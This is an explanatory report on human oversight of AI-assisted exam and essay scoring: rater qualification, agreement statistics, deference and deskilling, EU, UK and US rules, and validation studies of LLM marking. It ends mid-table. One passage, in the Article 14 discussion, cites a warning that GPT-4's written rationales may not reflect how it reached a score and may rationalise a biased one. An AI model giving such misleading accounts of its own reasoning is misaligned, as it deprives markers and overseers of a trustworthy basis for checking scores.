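# Human checking of AI-assisted assessment: where it is required and how loss of rater skill can be detected

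## AI scores, human raters and the ways of combining them

In AI-assisted assessment, a computer model proposes a score for an essay, exam answer, portfolio, recording or other piece of work, and a person accepts, edits or rejects it. One major reason to use it is the volume of work to be scored. More than 655,000 people sat the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, in 2012, according to ETS, the American organisation that runs it. Each faced two essay questions, which makes over 1.3 million essays for people to read against a rubric, the written description of what earns each mark. Older scoring software needed a stock of marked essays before it could score new ones, but a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can work from written instructions alone.

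The saving brings two risks. The person may let a wrong AI score through, and after a year of checking scores may have become worse at giving them. Detecting the second problem depends heavily on whether the programme still has blind scores for at least some of its essays. A blind score is one that a person gave without seeing the AI's score or another rater's.

### One essay and its proposed score

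*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes how several LLMs scored ninth-grade school-leaving essays from Estonia. The rubric has nine categories, including vocabulary, syntax and punctuation, each worth 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 27. Researchers submitted each essay one category at a time so that the mark for one category could not affect the next. The prompt contained the student's writing task, summaries of two source texts, a definition of each mark from 3 down to 0, and an instruction to explain the reasoning before giving the grade. The AI score is the sum of the nine marks. Scoring the whole ninth-grade set this way cost about $20 on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

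Two people had also marked every essay, and the researchers used the average of their marks as the reference score, meaning the best available estimate of the right score. A consensus that several experts reach without seeing the AI score is a stronger reference than this average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI score for an essay is 17 and that an examiner who hadn't seen that score would give the essay 14. The student may get 14, 17 or something in between, depending on who scores first and who sees which scores.

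### How raters qualify

The examiner's 14 is useful only if she applies the rubric as its writers intended. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) describes how a testing programme ensures this. Experts score a set of sample answers and agree on a consensus score for each. New raters (the people who score work against a rubric) study some of these samples with notes that explain the scores. They then take a qualifying test on other samples, with the consensus scores as the answer key. Raters who fail often get a second attempt. If they fail again, the programme retrains them or does not use them. Some programmes repeat the test before every scoring session.

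Once live scoring begins, programmes continue to check raters by inserting pre-scored answers into their queues and having senior staff rescore some of their ordinary work. Rescoring is the weaker check because a senior rater's own score is not a consensus. ETS illustrates its advice with two fictitious programmes. Every twentieth answer is pre-scored in the one where experienced raters work all year, and every tenth in the one where people score only during an annual trial of new questions.

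These checks can reveal several faults. Severity is how harshly a rater marks on average, while accuracy is how close the rater comes to the reference score on each piece of work. A person or a model can easily show no bias on average and still score individual pieces inaccurately. On the Estonian ninth-grade essays, OpenAI's o4-mini showed no average bias relative to the human marks because its high and low errors cancelled out, but its scores were off by an average of 2.68 points out of 27. GPT-4.1 marked the twelfth-grade essays 4.68 points too generously, and a prompt with stronger warnings against leniency reduced this only to 4.27.

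Rater calibration is how closely a rater's use of the scale matches the reference standard. Someone who never awards a 0 or a 3 can have the right average severity and still be badly calibrated. (The word has another meaning for models, where it concerns whether stated probabilities come true as often as they should.)

### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is exact agreement, the share of essays to which two raters give the same score. It has two defects. Raters who both hand out mostly 2s will agree often by luck, and a near miss counts the same as a wild one. Kappa deals with the luck:

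κ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

O is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the usual statistic in essay scoring, also gives partial credit when two scores are close but not identical. On a scale with n possible scores, a pair of scores d points apart gets a credit of 1 − (d / (n − 1))².

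Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, give an example in which two raters score three essays on a scale of 1 to 3. One rater gives 1, 2, 3 and the other gives 2, 1, 3, so they agree exactly on one essay in three. Under the quadratic weights, a match counts as 1, a one-point gap as 0.75 and a two-point gap as 0. The observed agreement, O, is therefore (0.75 + 0.75 + 1) / 3, or 0.833. The agreement expected by chance, E, is found by pairing every score from one rater with every score from the other. Of the nine pairs, three match, four are one point apart and two are two points apart, so E is (3 + 3 + 0) / 9, or 0.667. Kappa is (0.833 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667), or 0.50, but would be zero without the partial credit for one-point gaps.

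Changing the 3s to 4s, on a scale that now runs to 4, raises QWK to just under 0.79 (the paper prints 0.78), although the raters agree and disagree on exactly the same essays. This matters because a common rule, which Doewes and colleagues trace to earlier work by Williamson and others, requires a scoring model to have a QWK of at least 0.70 with human scores before a programme uses the two together. For one set of essays in a public collection, a model reached 0.675 when the target was the mean of two human scores, which fails the rule, and 0.702 when it was the sum of the same two scores, which passes. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, by Albatarni and Elsayed, also shows that the statistic can become unstable or misleading depending on the size of the dataset, the range of scores and how unevenly the essays are spread across that range.

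Agreement between human raters varies widely, and the lower it is, the harder it is to identify errors in an AI's scores. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) reports on nearly 15,000 school narratives from a southeastern U.S. state, where two trained raters agreed exactly about 91.4% of the time, with QWK between 0.94 and 0.96. An AI score two points away from both of those raters is very probably wrong. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), pairs of trained raters who could not see the LLM's scores had a weighted kappa of only 0.21 on 61 documents. With agreement that low, it is hard to call any single LLM score wrong with much confidence, but the LLM was clearly far more lenient overall, averaging 13.8 on one task where the humans averaged 9.6.

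### Five ways to divide the work

Law or a testing standard sometimes limits which arrangement can be used. Otherwise, the choice depends on cost, the stakes for the candidate and how good the AI scores are.

Under separate scoring, the human and the model score the essay independently, and a second person settles large disagreements. One of ETS's fictitious programmes, which uses a five-point scale, averages the human and automated scores. If they differ by more than one point, another person scores the essay and the programme averages all three scores. Under a similar rule with a tolerance of two points, the Estonian essay's scores of 14 and 17 would trigger another reading. If that reader gave it 15, the student would receive 15.3. This method produces a blind human score for every essay, and the extra reader's score is also blind if she doesn't see the first two.

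However, averaging can let a model's systematic errors into the mark without further review if they fall within the tolerance. ETS points out that a gap between a human and a model differs in kind from a gap between two humans. If essays are assigned to raters at random, one rater's quirks can line up with a particular group of candidates only by chance, whereas a model's errors may be systematic.

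In verification, the examiner reviews marks that the AI has already proposed. For example, she might open an essay with nine proposed marks totalling 17, lower vocabulary from 3 to 2 and syntax from 2 to 1, and save a total of 15. The records then hold the 17 and the 15, but not the 14 she would have given without the AI, and nobody can infer that score from them, even if she read the essay carefully. A programme has blind scores only for essays it sets aside for people to score without the AI. Teachers may end up verifying even where the software is good. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews in which high-school teachers indicated that they must still review essays for possible errors after receiving accurate predictions.

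Reversing the order preserves the examiner's independent score. She scores the essay, saves her 14 and only then sees the AI's 17, after which she may revise. If she moves to 15, the programme has a record of both how she scores alone and how far the AI score changed her mark. This works only if the software stores the 14 separately instead of overwriting it with the 15. However, she still has to read every essay in full, and she may take less care over her first score if she knows that an AI score will follow.

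Routing leaves most essays to the AI and sends the rest to people. In the system that Xiao and colleagues built, a fast scoring component computes a probability for each possible score and uses it as a measure of confidence. If confidence is low, the essay goes to a slower component that writes out an explanation, or to an outside judge, human or AI. If confidence is high, the AI's score stands and no person reads the essay. Blind human scores therefore exist only for essays that reach a person, and only if that person does not see the AI score first. Because routing selects difficult essays, an examiner who scores only these will look less accurate than she did on the ordinary mixture, even if her skill has not changed. ETS advises programmes that rely on automated scores alone to have people regularly rate a sample of responses as a check, and a random sample would supply the missing ordinary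 essays.

In check scoring, only human scores count towards the mark, and the AI is used only to flag odd ones. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe the version used for the GRE. One person scores every essay without seeing the score from e-rater, ETS's scoring software, and the programme then compares the two. The human score stands unless there is a discrepancy, in which case a second person reads the essay and the programme averages the two human scores. A second reader might give the Estonian essay 16, so the student would get 15, the average of 14 and 16, and the AI's 17 would not count. The second reading can show that the first rater was tired or, as ETS notes, that something in the essay unduly influenced the software.

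The same idea works on a small scale. Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025), in *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, took 70 handwritten exams that an instructor and two assistants had graded, and had GPT models score the answers 100 times under each setting. They averaged the runs and plotted the gap between the human and AI scores for each student. Exams whose gap falls outside the band expected to contain 95% of the gaps become candidates for regrading. The band is centred on the average gap, so a model that scores everyone generously does not cause every exam to be flagged, but the method also misses a grader who is too harsh with the entire class.

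People who rate AI outputs for training or evaluation work in the same arrangements. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, which raters judged accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater alone was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the humans did better, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

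### Deference, drift, deskilling and skill never acquired

In the same study, Jain and colleagues offered raters different kinds of help with the low-confidence sentences. Raters who saw the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation relied on it too much, while those who saw only search results and quoted evidence did not. This is a clear case of deference, which means giving way to the AI's judgement while it is on the screen. It doesn't imply that the raters had become worse at checking facts. They improved with practice over the study, and by then the more leading kinds of help did harm. The raters were online workers checking facts, so the result applies to trained examiners only by analogy.

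Rater drift is a change over time in a rater's severity, accuracy or use of the scale, whatever its cause. It happens even in programmes without AI. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test*, a study in which 46 experienced raters each scored up to 630 essays, treats pre-scored calibration sets as a way to control drift. One of ETS's fictitious programmes checks for drift directly by mixing 2,000 essays from the previous three years into the current queue without telling the raters which they are. If essays that originally earned a 2 now average 2.3, the difference exceeds the programme's limit of a quarter of a point, and staff look for the cause. It may be growing experience or a small change in training, and clearer training materials may be enough to correct the drift.

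Deskilling is a lasting fall in what a rater can do without the AI, caused by working with it. An invented case shows the evidence needed to establish it. An examiner scoring blind matches the reference score on 80 essays in 100. She then spends a year verifying AI scores. When she scores blind again, on essays of equal difficulty, she matches 68 in 100, and a refresher course does not restore her accuracy. Colleagues who kept scoring without the AI still match 80. The blind test rules out deference because she cannot see the AI's scores. The colleagues' results make it unlikely that a change in the rubric or the essays explains the fall, and the failed refresher suggests more than a few weeks' lack of practice. If any of this evidence were missing, the fall could be ordinary drift.

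Comparing accuracy before and after that year would not reveal low skill in a new examiner who joins during it and has only ever verified AI scores. Suppose his unaided accuracy, measured as agreement with reference scores when scoring blind, is 60% on his first day and 60% a year later. The comparison finds no fall because he has lost no skill, and his daily work may still look excellent. Xiao and colleagues report that LLM feedback can raise graders with little expertise to a level close to that of experts, but this result applies to graders who have the feedback in front of them and does not show how well they would score without it. A blind qualifying test would reveal his low accuracy on the first day, unless the programme has dropped the test because the AI now supplies the score.

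## What laws, regulators and testing standards require of the human

Most rules on AI-assisted scoring give a person the power to change an AI score, but they rarely require anyone to test whether that person could have scored the work without the AI. A programme that drops its blind qualifying test will therefore often break its own procedures but not the law. Only experiments can show whether checking works, and a legal duty to check scores is not evidence that it does.

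The rules vary in what they demand, and applying them all to one case makes them easier to compare. Suppose a marker approves 200 AI scores in an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and changes almost none of them. She may have read every word if the candidates wrote one-line answers, but if they wrote 300-word essays, she would have had to read 1,000 words a minute, several times an ordinary reading speed, with no time left to consider the rubric.

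### Which scoring systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places many of its duties on the providers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk. A provider develops or sells the system, and a deployer uses it. For essay scoring, the provider would typically be a software company and the deployer an exam board or school. Annex III lists high-risk uses. Its education entry, as reproduced in Media & Learning (2026), includes systems intended to decide admissions or "to evaluate learning outcomes". Its employment entry includes systems intended to evaluate job candidates, so software that scores an applicant's written exercise for an employer is probably high-risk too.

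A system can still be high-risk when a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page treats software as high-risk if it proposes grades for tests, quizzes or exams that count towards a final evaluation. A language app that corrects a learner's mistakes and leads to no credential falls outside this high-risk category. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, but that a high-risk system needs it to comply.

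Verification, where a person reviews marks that the AI has proposed, is therefore a high-risk use. Separate scoring and routing should also be high-risk uses, since in both the AI's score can count towards the mark. Check scoring, where only human scores count, may be exempt, because Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision. The Commission gives the example of a tool that tracks an instructor's grading over time and flags departures from the usual pattern. A human assessor looks into each flag, and the tool does not change any grades.

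The exemption less clearly covers ETS's use of e-rater on the GRE, because a discrepancy between the first reader's score and the software's can bring in a second reader and so change the mark. The exemption also excludes systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate someone automatically, and a lawyer could argue that scoring a named student's essay is profiling.

The employment entry also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Software that looks for examiners whose scores are drifting might therefore be high-risk for the examiners, even if it is exempt with respect to the students.

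The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) do not settle any of this. They state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act*, a notice from the e-Assessment Association (eAA), an industry body, gives 23 July 2026 as the closing date for the consultation on the draft.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), starts them on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. A system already on the market or in service by then comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. An education ministry could therefore run the same essay-scoring software until the summer of 2030 without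 meeting the oversight rules, and a private exam company could do so for as long as it did not significantly change the design. Much will depend on whether replacing one LLM with a newer one counts as a significant change.

### What the Act requires of the person and the employer

Article 14 governs how providers design high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, enable the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and remain aware of automation bias. Researchers generally use "automation bias" to mean accepting an automated output, or failing to look further, when the available evidence shows that the output is wrong. Article 14 uses the term more broadly, for a tendency to rely on the output automatically or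 too much.

A provider of essay-scoring software might meet these requirements by documenting the model's known errors, letting markers edit each mark and warning them about over-reliance. Article 14 does not require the marker to read the essay before seeing the AI score or to spend a minimum time on each essay. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where they check a match that the system has already proposed.

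Some providers will offer the model's written reasoning as the means of interpreting its score, but a marker who finds that reasoning convincing has not checked the score. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, cites a warning from Naismith and colleagues that GPT-4's rationales may not reflect how it arrived at a rating and may rationalise a score that depended on some biasing feature of the text.

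Article 26 sets out the exam board's own duties. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring unaided skill, since someone whose job is to notice a wrong essay score presumably needs to be able to score essays. But the article prescribes no test of competence and no interval for repeating one, so a board could point to a qualifying test that the marker passed five years ago. On the wording alone, I think a marker who has since lost the competence no longer qualifies, because the deployer must choose people who have it. Without a blind test, though, nobody would know about the loss.

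The Act's separate duty on AI literacy does not fill the gap, because knowing how an LLM works is a different skill from marking an essay. The duty already applies, but since July 2026 it has required organisations only to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, and it expressly does not oblige them to guarantee any individual's level.

The marker with a target of 200 approvals an hour has the power to override, and she may have had the right training. If the essays are long, her employer is most likely to fall short on its duty of support, which plausibly includes giving her enough time to read. The Act gives no figure for reading time, so regulators would have to make that argument themselves. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, that its awareness requirement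 is hard to enforce, and that its focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes. In this case, the context includes the hourly target, which the exam board sets.

Candidates will have some ways to press for compliance. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists a right to complain to a national market surveillance authority and a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. Fines for most breaches by providers and deployers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

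### Data protection and the rubber stamp

Data protection law applies to exam marking. The Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's written answers in a professional exam, and the examiner's comments on them, are personal data. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A mark that decides a university place very probably has such effects, but a weekly quiz mark probably does not.

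Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person has given explicit consent. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must still let the candidate obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

The EU's data protection authorities say in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that human oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Otherwise, one click by a marker would mean that a decision was no longer "solely" automated, and the article would protect almost nobody. A marker who spends 18 seconds on a 300-word essay has the authority to change the decision but can hardly have considered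 the essay.

The Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a lender with a score for a person who was then refused a loan. It argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because Article 22 would not cover the agency, and the lender that made the decision would generally be unable to explain the score.

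If an outside company supplies the AI scores and an exam board adopts nearly all of them, the company's score may itself be the decision under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, even though a marker approved it. The argument is weaker for a board that runs its own model, because that board is responsible for both the score and the approval, which leaves no gap between two organisations. In that case, the guidelines on token involvement support the same conclusion more directly.

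In either case, it would be hard to prove that a board draws strongly on AI scores. The obvious evidence is the override rate, the share of AI scores that raters change, but a rate of 1% could come from inattentive raters or from very good AI scores. Having raters score a sample of the same essays without seeing the AI scores would help to tell the two apart.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Approving 200 one-line answers in an hour could well count as meaningful involvement under this wording, but approving 200 essays in an hour probably would not.

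Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU, where the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The UK now generally allows significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets those affected make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or religion, which candidates sometimes write about. A UK testing company could therefore concede that nobody meaningfully checked its scores and still comply by offering a human review afterwards, but candidates who didn't ask for one would get no human judgement.

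### Ofqual's rule for England

AI cannot be the sole marker for GCSEs and A levels, the national exams that most pupils in England take at 16 and 18, or for the other qualifications that Ofqual regulates. Ofqual (2026) confirms in a blog post that using AI alone to award marks fails its requirement for human-based judgement in marking decisions. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, published by the awarding body Gateway Qualifications, cites Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Gateway also applies the rule to work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

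It is still unsettled how much human judgement is enough. In her summary, Williamson rules out AI as the "sole mechanism" for determining a mark, but in her introduction she rules it out as a "sole or primary marker". The difference matters for verification because the AI marks first. She discusses AI as a primary marker only hypothetically, describing designs in which people second-mark all or some of the answers, or only monitor the statistical properties of the scores. She calls the type and degree of human involvement needed for accountability a key regulatory question.

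If a marker approved AI scores for 200 essays an hour, the exam board could say that AI was not the sole marker because a person signed off every score. But the board would struggle to show that she had exercised judgement on essays she had no time to read. Ofqual has published no threshold for deciding such cases.

Ofqual is more open to AI where people remain the primary markers. In its blog post, it calls AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers, and Williamson mentions that AI could also find atypical answers. Jo Saxton, a former chief regulator, had already accepted AI for checking human marking and spotting errors, according to Schools Week, but insisted that it "cannot and will not replace humans". She said 70,000 markers marked 15 million scripts in a year.

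Her successor, Sir Ian Bauckham, has been less absolute. He told MPs on 13 January 2026 that AI was not yet ready to mark GCSE and A-level papers, as reported in Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). The next day, in *Ofqual boss*, an article for the education magazine Tes, Bauckham (2026) set out the difficulties AI would have to overcome first. Williamson likewise accepts that there are principled arguments for automated marking in high-stakes exams under the right conditions, but she finds that current evidence does not support a general case for it.

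Critics of such rules see a double standard, because human markers cannot fully explain their judgements either. The eAA also points to markers' fatigue, inconsistency and drift. Williamson describes the philosophical version of this argument by Zerilli and colleagues, who hold that AI systems are not substantially more opaque than people. She also cites Maclure's reply that the comparison looks at isolated individuals and ignores the institutions built to correct their errors. His example is the court system, which tries to neutralise judges' biases. Williamson sees a parallel in marking, where training, standardisation and monitoring serve the same purpose.

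Maclure's reply is good, but it defends a system of trained and monitored markers. It offers little support to a marker who approves AI scores outside that system, and it gets weaker if the board stops testing her because the AI now does the scoring. Williamson lists the loss of assessment expertise through reduced human marking among the risks that need investigation, monitoring and, if necessary, mitigation, but her working paper does not require exam boards to do any of this.

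### The United States and the professional standards

US federal law does not require a human to mark each answer in a state's school tests. Instead, the US Department of Education reviews the evidence behind each state's testing system. Its *A State's Guide to the U.S. Department of Education's Assessment Peer Review Process* (2018) suggests that a state using machine scoring might submit, among other things, evidence that the machine's scores are comparable to those of human scorers. Texas has been able to let software score most written answers on its state tests and send about a quarter to people. The 200-an-hour marker would break no federal rule on human involvement, but her approvals would be poor evidence of comparability because she had seen the AI's scores first.

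American testing programmes also look to the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three professional bodies for education research, psychology and educational measurement. The *Standards* are not law, but regulators and contracts can require programmes to follow them. They accept automated scoring of complex answers if the developer documents the basis for the algorithm and its accuracy. For human scoring, they call on developers to specify how they select, train, qualify and monitor scorers, and how they check whether scoring drifts over time.

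These provisions come closer than any of the laws to protecting unaided skill, but they predate LLM scoring and do not say whether a person who only verifies AI scores counts as a scorer. If she does, the programme should qualify her and monitor her scoring for drift. Even then, the programme could measure her agreement with colleagues who had seen the same AI scores, and they might all agree because they had all deferred to the AI.

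The international standard ISO/IEC 17024 (2012) requires bodies that issue professional certificates to monitor examiners' performance and the reliability of their judgements. It also does not specify whether examiners make those judgements with or without seeing an AI score.

| Rule | Decision that needs a human | When the human acts | Powers the human must have | Must anyone show that she can still score unaided? |
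|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems) | Use of a high-risk system to evaluate learning outcomes or job candidates | While the system is in use; no fixed point for each score | To disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system | No explicit duty; Article 26 requires "necessary competence" but no test |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies | Before the decision; on request under the contract and consent exceptions | Authority and competence to change the decision | No |
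| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision based on sensitive data, unless an exception applies; other significant decisions need only safeguards | Before the decision, or afterwards if the candidate asks | To take a meaningful part in the decision, or to intervene in it later | No |
| Ofqual's rules for England | Every mark in a regulated qualification | During marking; how much involvement is enough remains open | To judge the work against the mark scheme | No explicit duty; Williamson names lost expertise as a risk |
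| US federal review of state tests | None for each individual answer | When the state gathers evidence on the machine's scores | None specified for each answer | No |
| *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* | None; automated scoring is acceptable with documented evidence | Before and during any human scoring | To apply the rubric as a qualified scorer | Partly: qualification and drift checks for scorers, with no express rule that they be blind to AI scores |

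## Validation studies of which responses need a human score

These rules leave most programmes some freedom over where their raters spend time. A programme that has time for a careful human reading of only a third of its essays needs to know which third to pick. The main evidence comes from validation studies, which compare AI scores with the scores that people have already given to the same work. To make this choice, the programme needs both high average agreement and AI errors that are concentrated in essays it can identify before anyone reads them. Often the errors are not concentrated in this way.

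### Where the errors gather

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) used 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities had already marked on the usual UK scale of 0 to 100. In March 2026, three LLMs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, marked them again without seeing any marked examples. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model and tested the models on the other 608.

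The best quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), an agreement statistic that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. All three figures came from averaging the models' marks, and all are below the 0.70 that programmes commonly require.

Every model bunched its marks towards the middle of the scale. The AI marks were off by 3.8 on average where staff had given 60 to 64, but they were 11.6 too high for work that staff had marked below 50 and 11.9 too low for First-class work (70 or above).

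Some of this gap comes from inconsistency in the human marks, though most of it comes from the models. Earlier studies of UK psychology degrees found correlations between first and second markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93. If the correlation is 0.7 and one marker puts an assignment ten marks above the average, a second marker will on average put it only seven above, so even another person would seem to under-mark the best work by about three marks.

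Better instructions did not fix the bunching of marks. Warning the models that LLMs tend to squeeze marks into the middle made none of them more accurate, and neither did giving them the university's full rubric. Claude marked harshly overall, and adding 3.9 to each of its marks afterwards cut its average error slightly, from 7.4 marks to 6.7. Stretching its marks to match the spread of the human marks pushed the error back up to 7.6, because stretching also enlarged the mistakes.

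Bunching makes it hard to choose which essays need a human score, because a programme can see the AI's mark but not the mark a person would have given. The AI may well give an essay that deserves 75 about 63, a mark that suggests sound but unremarkable work. Sending people only the essays with the AI's highest and lowest marks would miss it.

Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a smaller British study in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays against seven criteria, under four prompts. Weak essays again gained marks and strong ones lost them, and one AI mark differed from the human mark by 40. But the AI's average mark was usually higher than the human markers' average, whereas all three models in the psychology study were harsher than humans. A correction that works in one department could therefore make marks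 less accurate in another. The AI's overall marks also matched the human marks better than its marks for individual criteria did, so a plausible total can hide errors that cancel out.

Differences between institutions are harder to explain. The averaged AI marks were off by 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge. Manchester Metropolitan had more work at the ends of the scale, but Corsi and colleagues calculated that this accounted for only about an eighth of the difference. Even among assignments that staff had marked in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The type of task mattered too, at least for bias. At Manchester Metropolitan, the AI under-marked research reports by 6.0 marks and coursework essays by only 1.4. The study could not separate the effects of the assignments, the students' writing and local marking habits. A programme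 therefore has good reason to have people score everything from a new institution or type of task, and to compare those scores with the AI's, before it routes any responses.

### AI-written essays and missing evidence

Automated scoring also works less well on responses unlike those its developers expected. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten LLMs write 200 essays each on two GRE questions. GRE raters scored the essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that a machine had written them, and ETS's e-rater scored them too. E-rater gave higher average scores than the raters did for all ten models. Essays by OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 5.32 from e-rater and 4.67 from the raters. The gap was widest for the weakest model, an early version of Meta's Llama, whose essays averaged 4.04 from e-rater and 1.82 from the raters.

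According to ETS's explanation in *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026), the company developed e-rater on human essays, in which clean grammar and clear organisation usually accompany good reasoning. The software could therefore use grammar and organisation as signs of good reasoning, but an LLM can write faultless sentences around a thin argument.

E-rater is not an LLM, and the essays came from 2023 and 2024 models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to newer systems, although the weakness might. In the psychology study, measurable language features, together with the institution, explained between 32% and 37% of the variation in each LLM's marks but only 11% of the variation in the staff's. Complex sentences were associated with higher AI marks but had no detectable relationship with the human marks.

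Scoring systems commonly screen out essays that are off-topic, repetitive, memorised or of unusual length, and a programme can send these to a person. Hao argues that the screen should also catch AI-written essays where these are forbidden. He reports that detectors can find them with high accuracy but will need updating as new models appear. He expects most of the difficulty to be in unsupervised work, since a supervised exam can keep AI tools out. The screen should also catch technical failures. Corsi and colleagues had to drop one assignment because one model returned no mark and the other two gave marks about 50 below the human mark. The software had probably failed to process the file properly.

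In other cases the AI lacks evidence that the rubric requires. In *I Code or AI Code*, Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rate 87 recorded sessions in Hong Kong kindergartens on CLASS, a standard observation scale that scores each of ten aspects of teaching from 1 to 7. GPT-5 worked only from transcripts, which leave out gestures, facial expressions and what the children were doing.

The AI agreed with human raters more closely on emotional support and the quality of teachers' feedback than on the more procedural or context-dependent parts of classroom organisation and instruction. The researchers had expected the closest agreement on instructional language, because a transcript preserves it. A programme could have a person score the criteria that the AI scores badly and leave the rest to the AI, but it would have to test each criterion, because the wording of the rubric is evidently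 a poor guide to which ones the AI scores well. Results may also be worse on ordinary recordings, because the researchers excluded 83% of their videos, largely to get clear speech from a single teacher.

### Confidence and disagreement as signals

Because the errors aren't confined to one part of the scale, many researchers have tried sending a response to a human scorer when the model's confidence falls below a set threshold. A programme can obtain a confidence value by prompting the model for one, by using the probability the model assigns to its chosen score, or by running the model several times and counting how often the score stays the same.

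Asking the models how confident they were did not help identify which psychology assignments needed a human score. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a confidence of 62 out of 100 on 56% of its attempts, regardless of how accurate the mark was. GPT-5.4's confidence was slightly higher when its errors were larger. Running the models again would not have helped much either, because each one gave nearly the same mark every time, even when it was wrong.

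The results are better for short answers. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) used conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematical reasoning. Three experts and several LLMs each decided whether a student had met a given criterion, for a total of 2,100 decisions. Burleigh, who works at the education non-profit Khan Academy, then measured how often an LLM reported higher confidence in a randomly chosen correct decision than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance would give 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 86%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached only 68% because it reported nearly the same confidence for every decision.

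*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested all three kinds of confidence on 4,562 answers to school science questions, which an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, judged right or wrong. None was good enough alone. The researchers also grouped answers with similar meanings and checked how people had marked each group. If people had marked nearly every answer in a group the same way, a new answer like them was probably safe to leave to the AI. If the marks were evenly split between right and wrong, leaving it to the AI was riskier. Combining this measure with the model's confidence worked best, but people had to mark a tenth of the answers first.

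Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) added retraining in *CHiL(L)Grader*, a system that sends low-confidence answers to a teacher and retrains the model on the corrected grades before the next batch. The model's raw confidence was around 99% even for wrong grades, so they rescaled it against answers that people had already graded. The table compares these tests.

| Test | Share the AI kept | Agreement with human scores on that share | Agreement on the rest |
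|---|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues, school science, right or wrong | 60% | 90% correct | About 41% correct (by subtraction) |
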